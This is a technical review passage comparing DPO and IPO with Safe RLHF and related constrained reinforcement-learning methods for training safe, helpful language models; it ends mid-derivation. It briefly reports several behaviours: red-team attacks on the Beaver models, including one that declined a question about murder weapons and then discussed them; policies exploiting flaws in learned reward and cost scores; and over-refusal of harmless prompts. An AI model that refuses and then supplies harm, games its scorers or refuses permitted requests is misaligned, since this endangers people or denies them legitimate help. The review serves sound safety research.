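# Supervised preference losses versus constrained reinforcement learning for training safe and helpful language models

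## Training on preferences and on safety labels

A large language model is first trained to predict text, which does not by itself make it a useful or safe assistant. Developers therefore have people (or another model) compare answers, then train the language model to favour the kind of answer they preferred. To make it safe as well as helpful, developers also need judgements of safety, which often conflict with judgements of helpfulness.

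There are two main ways to train on such judgements. In constrained reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and separate networks score them for helpfulness and harm. Training raises the helpfulness score while keeping the measured harm below a limit. Safe RLHF, from 2023, is the standard example. A supervised preference loss is computed directly on a stored file of answer pairs, so it needs no scoring networks or newly generated answers. The best-known are DPO (direct preference optimisation) and IPO (identity preference optimisation). These losses need less computation and are much simpler to run. Researchers disagree about whether they produce models as safe and helpful as the constrained method does, and about how they would have to change to do so.

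### Comparisons, rewards and a penalty for drifting

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Preference training starts from this model. A frozen copy serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training limits how far the model being trained, called the policy $\pi$, can move from it. Both are probability distributions over texts. For example, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers the prompt $x$ with the text $y$.

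Then come the preference pairs. In the standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Call the preferred answer the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. To get from these choices to a score, the recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

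$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 between two answers gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. DPO depends on this fact. A reward model is a network trained under this assumption to make the recorded choices between pairs of answers as probable as possible.

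The last step trains the policy to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can move toward texts on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

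Generating text is a discrete step, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly to this objective. The usual tool is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO adds a critic, a network that estimates expected reward, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the critic's extra memory and computation among the approach's drawbacks. Training then uses four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic. A safety constraint adds a fifth, a cost model that scores harm.

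### Deriving DPO

DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. Fix one prompt, and write the objective as a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

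The normaliser $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

This is an exact solution, and as it stands nobody can use it, because $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could possibly write. But the formula also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

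$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy for a reward therefore determines that reward up to a term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

A small example shows how the normalizing constant cancels. Suppose only two answers exist, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factors $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 7.39 and 1, so the weighted probabilities are 1.48 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum gives optimal probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. $\beta$ times the log-ratio of optimal to reference probability is then 0.59 for the first answer and −0.41 for the second. These values differ by 1.00, the true gap between the rewards,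 although neither equals the true reward for its answer.

What remains is to replace the unknown optimal policy by the policy in training and to fit it to the recorded choices, as one would fit a reward model. Write $h$ for the log-ratio margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

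The training loss is the average of $L_{\text{DPO}}$ over the dataset. Each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the model could degenerate. The method needs only two models, the policy and the reference model. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. None of those tasks included a separate limit on harm.

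### One-sided labels and the fixed target of IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite solution. Often there is no finite solution. If annotators always prefer one answer to another, fitting a probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model no longer works.

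This case is likely to arise with real preference data. A dataset usually contains a given pair of answers only once, with one label, so the observed preference is 100% even if a larger panel would have split 80 to 20. The same applies to an answer that never wins in the data, and there are so many possible texts that most answers appear once or not at all.

Reinforcement learning seems less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to the separately trained reward model, which in practice underfits one-sided labels. Its reward gaps therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental regularization.

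IPO puts a brake back on purpose. It keeps the KL penalty but replaces the unbounded reward by the probability that an answer would beat a typical alternative, which cannot exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same diagnosis in a safety setting: DPO's implicit reward has no bound and can swamp the KL term, whereas the preferences in IPO are bounded. The closed-form solution is as before, with the new quantity in place of the reward. To turn it into a loss on stored pairs, one reads every pair in both directions. Read with the winner first, it asks for a margin of $1/\beta$; read with the loser first, it asks for a margin of 0. The average of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, which gives

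$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

(The paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$.) The margin has a fixed target, and overshooting costs as much as falling short.

Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the same answer is always preferred. IPO's best policy then gives the preferred answer a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% for $\beta = 10$, 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 99% for $\beta = 0.1$. DPO goes to 100% in all three cases. The paper's experiments match this. With three possible answers in a clear order of preference, 18,000 training steps and ten repetitions, DPO converged on the top answer for every $\beta$ tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference distribution when the penalty was strong. These toy problems have only a few possible answers and no language model, so they establish the mechanism but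 not how much it matters at scale, where training stops long before convergence.

### One pair through both losses

In this example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −48 to the winner of a pair and −40 to the loser, which makes the loser $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely. (Whole answers have very small probabilities because the probabilities of all their words multiply.) With $\beta$ set to 0.1 for both losses, IPO's target margin is 5. "Push" is the rate at which each loss falls as the margin grows, so a positive push raises the margin and a negative push lowers it.

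| Margin | Likelier answer under the policy | DPO loss | DPO push | IPO loss | IPO push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | loser, 3,000 times | 0.693 | 0.050 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | loser, 20 times | 0.474 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | winner, 7 times | 0.313 | 0.027 | 25 | −10 |
| 20 | winner, 160,000 times | 0.127 | 0.012 | 225 | −30 |
| 50 | winner, about 10¹⁸ times | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 2,025 | −90 |

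Because the losses have different scales, we can compare the signs of the two pushes but not their sizes. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Even at a margin of 20, where the policy already overwhelmingly favours the winner, it still pushes the margin higher. IPO's push is zero at a margin of 5 and reverses above that.

At IPO's target, though, the loser is still 20 times as likely as the winner. The target sets only the change from the reference model, so if the reference model prefers the loser strongly enough, even a perfect IPO fit leaves the order wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero IPO loss guarantees a wrong ranking when the reference model's log-odds for the winner lie below $-1/(2\beta)$. This matters for safety training. If the winner is a refusal and the loser is a harmful answer that the fine-tuned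 model readily gives, the same limit that keeps IPO from overfitting also preserves the model's preference for the harmful answer. A smaller $\beta$ would help (0.05 raises the target to 10, which is enough to reverse the order here), but it would also let the model move further from the reference model on every other pair.

Neither loss determines the probabilities themselves. The margin is 5 if the preferred answer's log-probability rises from −48 to −46 and the rejected answer's falls from −40 to −43. It is also 5 if they fall from the same starting values to −58 and −55, respectively. Both losses score these outcomes the same, even though the preferred answer becomes much less likely in the second case, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

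### Why a helpfulness label is not enough

So far "preferred" has had one meaning, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) shows by example why it needs two, one for helpfulness and one for harm. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B explains how to do it. An annotator told to judge helpfulness should choose B, which is more complete and better organised, but should choose A when told to judge harm. If DPO is trained on the helpfulness label, the loss works as designed and makes the policy more likely to help would-be killers.

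If annotators give only one overall verdict, each must decide for themselves how much harm a good answer may do, so the labels mix different standards. *Safe RLHF* therefore has annotators rank the two answers in each pair separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

A harmlessness ranking still only compares two answers. If both explain how to build a weapon, the less harmful one is ranked higher, and a preference loss then trains the model towards an answer it should not give. If both are harmless, the ranking records a difference that may not matter. A safety label adds an absolute threshold by marking each answer safe or unsafe without regard to the other. Dai and colleagues had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. With two such labels, a pair is safe-safe, unsafe-unsafe or mixed. In a mixed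 pair, a helpfulness label that favours the unsafe answer conflicts with the safety labels. Several of the supervised methods are essentially different rules for handling that conflict.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

*BeaverTails* was the first dataset to provide separate labels at scale. It contains 361,903 comparisons covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs. Researchers comparing the two families of methods have relied on its sibling, PKU-SafeRLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the full version, which has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 answers with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. The labels cover up to 19 kinds of harm, from insults to human trafficking, and rate the severity of unsafe answers on three levels.

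Much of this material is synthetic. Alpaca3-70B, a language model, generated 63.6% of the prompts from written guidelines and examples for each category of harm. An uncensored model generated another 14%. Smaller Alpaca models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, generated the answers. For each prompt, the team sampled one answer at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied, then kept those that were readable and unlike one another. More than 28 annotators and an AI system labelled the results together.

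Ji and colleagues also tested whether separate labels improve results. They trained three Alpaca models both with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single overall preference and with Safe RLHF on the separate labels. Alpaca2, the second of the three, beat its untrained version on harmlessness in 88.6% of comparisons when trained with the single label and 94.0% when trained with separate ones. On helpfulness, the figures were 84.3% and 87.4%. For the oldest model, harmlessness barely differed (86.1% with the single label and 86.5% with separate ones). Because the algorithm changed along with the labels, the experiment can't separate the effect of better labels from that of the constraint. The same confound recurs throughout the literature. A model trained with a supervised loss on helpfulness rankings alone gets less information than one trained with Safe RLHF, so a worse result is only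 weak evidence against supervised losses themselves.

Most of the head-to-head tests use a smaller release, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, who list four earlier papers that use it, give its size as about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. An entry holds

- a prompt and two answers to it;
- a label for the more helpful answer;
- a label for the safer answer;
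- a safety label on each of the two answers.

Some entries mark an unsafe answer as the more helpful one, which is the serial-killer case in the data themselves.

### Measuring safety and helpfulness

The helpfulness score is usually the average output of a reward model on a trained policy's answers to the test prompts. Since Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, researchers must fix the scale by convention. Kim and colleagues set the fine-tuned starting model at 0 and a DPO model trained on helpfulness labels at 10. Scores on that scale cannot be compared with scores from papers that use other anchors. Some studies instead have a general model such as GPT-4 grade the answers.

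The harmless ratio is the share of answers that a judge rates safe. When the judge is a cost model, an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. When the judge is GPT-4, Kim and colleagues ask it for a harmlessness score from 0 to 10 and count answers that score above 5 as safe. The two methods can classify the same answer differently.

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) defines attack success rate as the percentage of malicious prompts that yield unsafe output, so lower is better. It measures this rate on four collections of such prompts: Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that produces gibberish or declines every prompt also scores very well.

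Those safety measures miss over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. The common benchmark, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts, including questions such as how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues count partial and full refusals together. Cherednichenko and Klypa report the percentage of harmless instructions that a model rejects on XSTest and another benchmark, OR-Bench. Small differences on such sets deserve little weight, because with 200 unsafe prompts and a harmless ratio near 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

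### What would count as a match

A supervised loss matches constrained reinforcement learning if the two methods produce models that are equally safe, equally helpful and equally prone to over-refusal, as scored by a judge that was not used in training with either method. It beats constrained reinforcement learning if its models do better on at least one of these measures and no worse on the others.

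Each condition rules out an easy way to score well. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a model that always refuses has a harmless ratio of 100%. A helpfulness score guards against this only partly, because PKU-SafeRLHF builds its prompts around categories of harm, and an average over them reveals little about how a model treats an innocent question that contains an alarming word. The separate test for over-refusal covers such questions.

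Methods have to be compared at equal levels of harmlessness because each has a setting that makes the model more cautious or more permissive, such as the cost limit in Safe RLHF or $\beta$ in DPO. Suppose one model is 98% harmless and refuses 12% of innocent prompts, and another is 90% harmless and refuses 3%. These results don't establish which method is better, because a stricter setting might give the second model exactly the same rates as the first. Most papers report a single setting for each method, which is enough to rank them only when one model is ahead on every measure.

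The hardest condition to meet is an independent judge. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy against a reward model and a cost model. If the same models, or similar ones trained on the same labels, then grade the policy, their scores will not reveal whatever flaws in them the policy has learned to exploit. Supervised losses have a milder version of this problem, because the scores of a judge trained on the same labels will reflect the same annotators' habits. An outside judge such as GPT-4 avoids the shared labels but has its own biases. Kim and colleagues warn that it may favour safer answers even when it is meant to judge only helpfulness. Five human annotators who judged three of their models found the plain fine-tuned model the most helpful, but neither the reward model nor GPT-4 ranked it first.

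## Safe RLHF, the constrained method to be matched

Researchers usually test supervised safety losses against Safe RLHF as the baseline. In the version that Dai and colleagues built at Peking University, PPO raises the reward while an adjustable weight on harm keeps the average cost under its limit.

The labels came from 70 annotators who had passed a test that most of about 200 candidates failed. They agreed with one another more often when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). Even with separate rankings, they disagreed on about a third of judgements, and any method trained on the labels inherits that noise.

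### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model is a copy of LLaMA-7B whose last layer outputs one number. Dai and colleagues fitted it to the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model starts from the same network, but a limit on cost requires a threshold between safe and unsafe answers, which rankings alone can't provide.

The safety labels supply it. Let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. For a pair in which $y_a$ is the more harmful answer and $y_b$ the less harmful, the loss is

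$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_a)-C(y_b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(y_a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(y_b)\big)$$

The first term ranks the two answers by cost. The other two push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it, as if the annotator had also compared each answer with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero.

If both answers are safe and the model gives them costs of −1 and −3, the three loss terms are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.05, which total 0.49. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13 but raises the total to 4.49, because both safe answers now have positive costs.

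A cost model trained on rankings alone predicted 69.5% of the harmlessness rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance. With the label terms, the first-round cost model predicted 74.5% of the rankings and 95.6% of the labels. Accuracy on the labels fell to about 85% in the two later rounds.

### The constraint and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues first write down a hard constraint: every answer the policy might give to any prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replace it with an expected-cost constraint:

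$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The average cost had to stay below 0 in the first round of training and below −3 in the next two.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with a variable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

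$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

When the policy violates the limit, $J_C$ is positive, so a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. The best $\lambda$ is smaller once the policy is strictly within the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

At each step the policy writes two answers to every prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score the finished texts. A penalty for drifting from the reference model lowers the reward and raises the cost, token by token. PPO then computes an advantage for each score, which is how far the score was above or below a critic network's prediction. In effect, training raises the probability of tokens with a high combined advantage, $(A_R - \lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates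 from growing with the multiplier $\lambda$, and PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than 10% in one update. An extra supervised loss on ordinary instruction data helps preserve the model's general abilities.

Then the multiplier moves:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive. Safe RLHF estimates $J_C$ with a moving average of recent costs, and uses a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards.

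The next example follows one cycle. A user asks for something dangerous, and the policy can give instructions (reward 4, cost 3) or refuse (reward 1, cost −2). The cost limit is 0, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, larger than in the paper so that the changes are visible. The average costs are invented, but the multipliers and scores are calculated from the formulas.

| Step | $\lambda$ | Average cost over the batch | Score of the instructions | Score of the refusal |
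| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | +4 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | +3 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.73 | +1 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.79 | −2 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −4 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.51 | −3 | 1.62 | 1.34 |

The refusal scores higher whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ is above 0.6. Training favours the instructions at step 1 and the refusal from step 2. Average cost then falls, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit. While the cost stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and by step 6 the instructions score higher again. If the policy shifts back towards the instructions, costs rise and the cycle repeats.

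### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model that gave harmful and harmless answers about equally often. They ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used fresh answers from the latest model, new labels, and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the model by searching for prompts that got past its training, and added the successful ones to the data. Some attacks used role play or asked for the advantages of something harmful. Another weakness was refusing a request but still giving harmful information. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer and then discussed which weapons would suit.

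As the model changed, the share of labelled pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44% in the first round to 6% in the third. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer made up only 15% of the first round and 11% of the third.

Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful on the evaluation prompts, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Humans and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 were:

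| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |
| Human annotators | +364 | +238 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 about 80%.

This is good evidence that the procedure works, since neither judge was the cost model used in training. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt, because Safe RLHF built its own evaluation set and drew part of it from a held-out tenth of the red-teaming prompts, so the test resembled the attacks the model had trained on. The evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal separately. The headline result came after three rounds of new prompts and labels, whereas a supervised loss trained once on a fixed dataset gets at most one.

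The paper's test of the multiplier itself is more controlled. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Harmlessness was sacrificed for helpfulness at the two lowest weights, and the reverse happened at the three highest. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

In theory a fixed weight could do just as well. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the constrained problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with the multiplier fixed at its best value. So either the best weight lay between those tested (there is a wide gap between 2 and 5), or changing the weight during training helps an imperfect optimiser, and the experiment doesn't show which. The multiplier removes the need to search for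 the weight, but the developer still has to choose a cost limit.

### Memory, sampling and learned scores

Safe RLHF needs six networks, compared with DPO's two, because it adds a second critic to the five networks of PPO with a cost model. This critic estimates advantages for cost. The policy also has to generate new answers before every update. A round of training took Dai and colleagues 10 to 20 hours on eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, depending on the length of the answers. They put the cost of training equipment at about $120,000 and that of annotation at about $70,000. A supervised loss that used the same labels would save much of the equipment cost but none of the annotation cost.

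Some of this overhead comes from PPO rather than the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler REINFORCE-family algorithm, which needs no critic because it compares each answer with another sampled answer to the same prompt. It still samples during training and needs the reward and cost models.

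To limit how far the policy could exploit flaws in those learned scores, Dai and colleagues used a small human evaluation and separate scoring models to pick a checkpoint from each run that was well trained but not yet over-optimised. They did the same for the methods they compared with Safe RLHF.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this as unsafe. A policy trained against such scores could learn to avoid the words, which would encourage over-refusal.

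They also give a structural reason for such errors. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. This argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, which includes both answers' labels with every pair and so counts each label once for every comparison its answer appears in. The examples of misjudged answers are better evidence, as is the 15% error rate on safety labels in the later rounds. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on safety labels alone and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit, so their method still constrains average cost.

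### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. A stricter limit of −3 would rule out this model but allow one with costs of −12 and +5.

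Peng and colleagues also found this problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer. This follows from the multiplier update, which shrinks $\lambda$ once the average cost is below the limit and so gives reward more weight on every prompt, including those where the model still gives harmful answers.

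Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), penalises only the positive part of each cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two answers above now contribute 0 and 5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Because no contribution is negative, the average penalty is zero only if every contribution is zero, so driving it to zero would satisfy the hard constraint. The usual Lagrangian theory may no longer apply, because it requires some policy to fall strictly below the limit, and the rectified average can never go below zero. RePO therefore treats $\lambda$ as a penalty coefficient that can rise to a cap but never falls. In each batch, all answers affect the policy through their reward, but only unsafe ones incur the penalty.

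Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
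| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO outperformed Safe RLHF on every measure. The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because the cost model in the third column is the one RePO trained against, and GPT-4, which judged a largely different set of prompts, rated far fewer answers safe. RePO also did not meet the hard constraint, since 4% of its Alpaca-7B answers still had positive costs. No ordinary language model can meet that constraint exactly, because such models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

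High-confidence safe RLHF addresses a different uncertainty, which is that a model's average cost on a sample of answers may be lower than its true average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues make the training constraint pessimistic by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

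Suppose 400 held-out answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is 0.4, and the 90% upper bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 0.4, or about +0.01, so the model fails even though its measured average meets the limit. With 1,600 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about −0.24 and the model would pass.

In 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared the algorithm's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred the algorithm's answers on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, it preferred the algorithm's on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties.

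The guarantee covers only the average learned cost, so very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones (safety compensation). It also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in Safe RLHF. A high-confidence bound below zero on their scale therefore does not establish that most answers are safe, or even that the average answer is.

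The later paper *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the costs of the new model and of the reference model from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank, so the worst 1% of one model's answers is compared with the worst 1% of the other's. The paper reports better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, with competitive helpfulness. However, its constraint adds up only the ranks at which the new model is safer, so higher costs among the worst answers do not count against the model. The method allows more weight to be given to the highest costs, which makes those answers matter more.

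### Keeping the multiplier steady

The cycle in the worked example is a known weakness of methods that update a policy and a multiplier in turn. Huang and colleagues describe such training as often unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why with a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each step moves the players around it and slightly outward. With a step size of 0.5, their distance from the solution grows by 12% per step. The average of their positions can still approach the solution, and standard guarantees for constrained training apply to such averages. But developers release the last model, and averaging the policies from a whole training run is impractical.

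The optimistic primal-dual method adds a prediction to each update. In the language-model version, the multiplier moves along $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is its current gradient and $g_{t-1}$ the previous one. This extrapolates the latest change in the gradient one step ahead. In the worked example, average cost drops from +3 to +1 between steps 2 and 3. At step 3, the ordinary rule still raises the multiplier, while the optimistic rule lowers it even though the cost is still above the limit.

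Li and colleagues prove that with this correction the last policy and multiplier converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets the constraints by some margin, and that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that training can set the policy to exactly any distribution over answers. For a policy with parameters, such as a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for long texts, so the bound may be very loose in practice.

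Li and colleagues' experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the ordinary one on both reward and safety. But they deliberately chose settings that would destabilise the ordinary method. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one Dai and colleagues used, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was 12 to 50 times theirs. The result shows that optimism makes constrained training more tolerant of bad settings, but not that Safe RLHF oscillates enough at its published settings to produce a worse model.

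## The 2024 test in which ordinary DPO lost to reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF limits average cost and also trains on answers that the policy has just written. Either could explain an advantage over DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with ordinary PPO, which also trains on fresh answers but only maximises reward, with no cost model or Lagrange multiplier. Safety affected training only through the preference labels, which favoured the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. DPO trained on the same labels and still lost by a wide margin, which made the study the main early evidence that supervised preference losses do not match reinforcement learning.

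### Probability on answers outside the data

Xu and colleagues illustrate their theoretical argument with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives $y_3$. The data contain one comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Because the two reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

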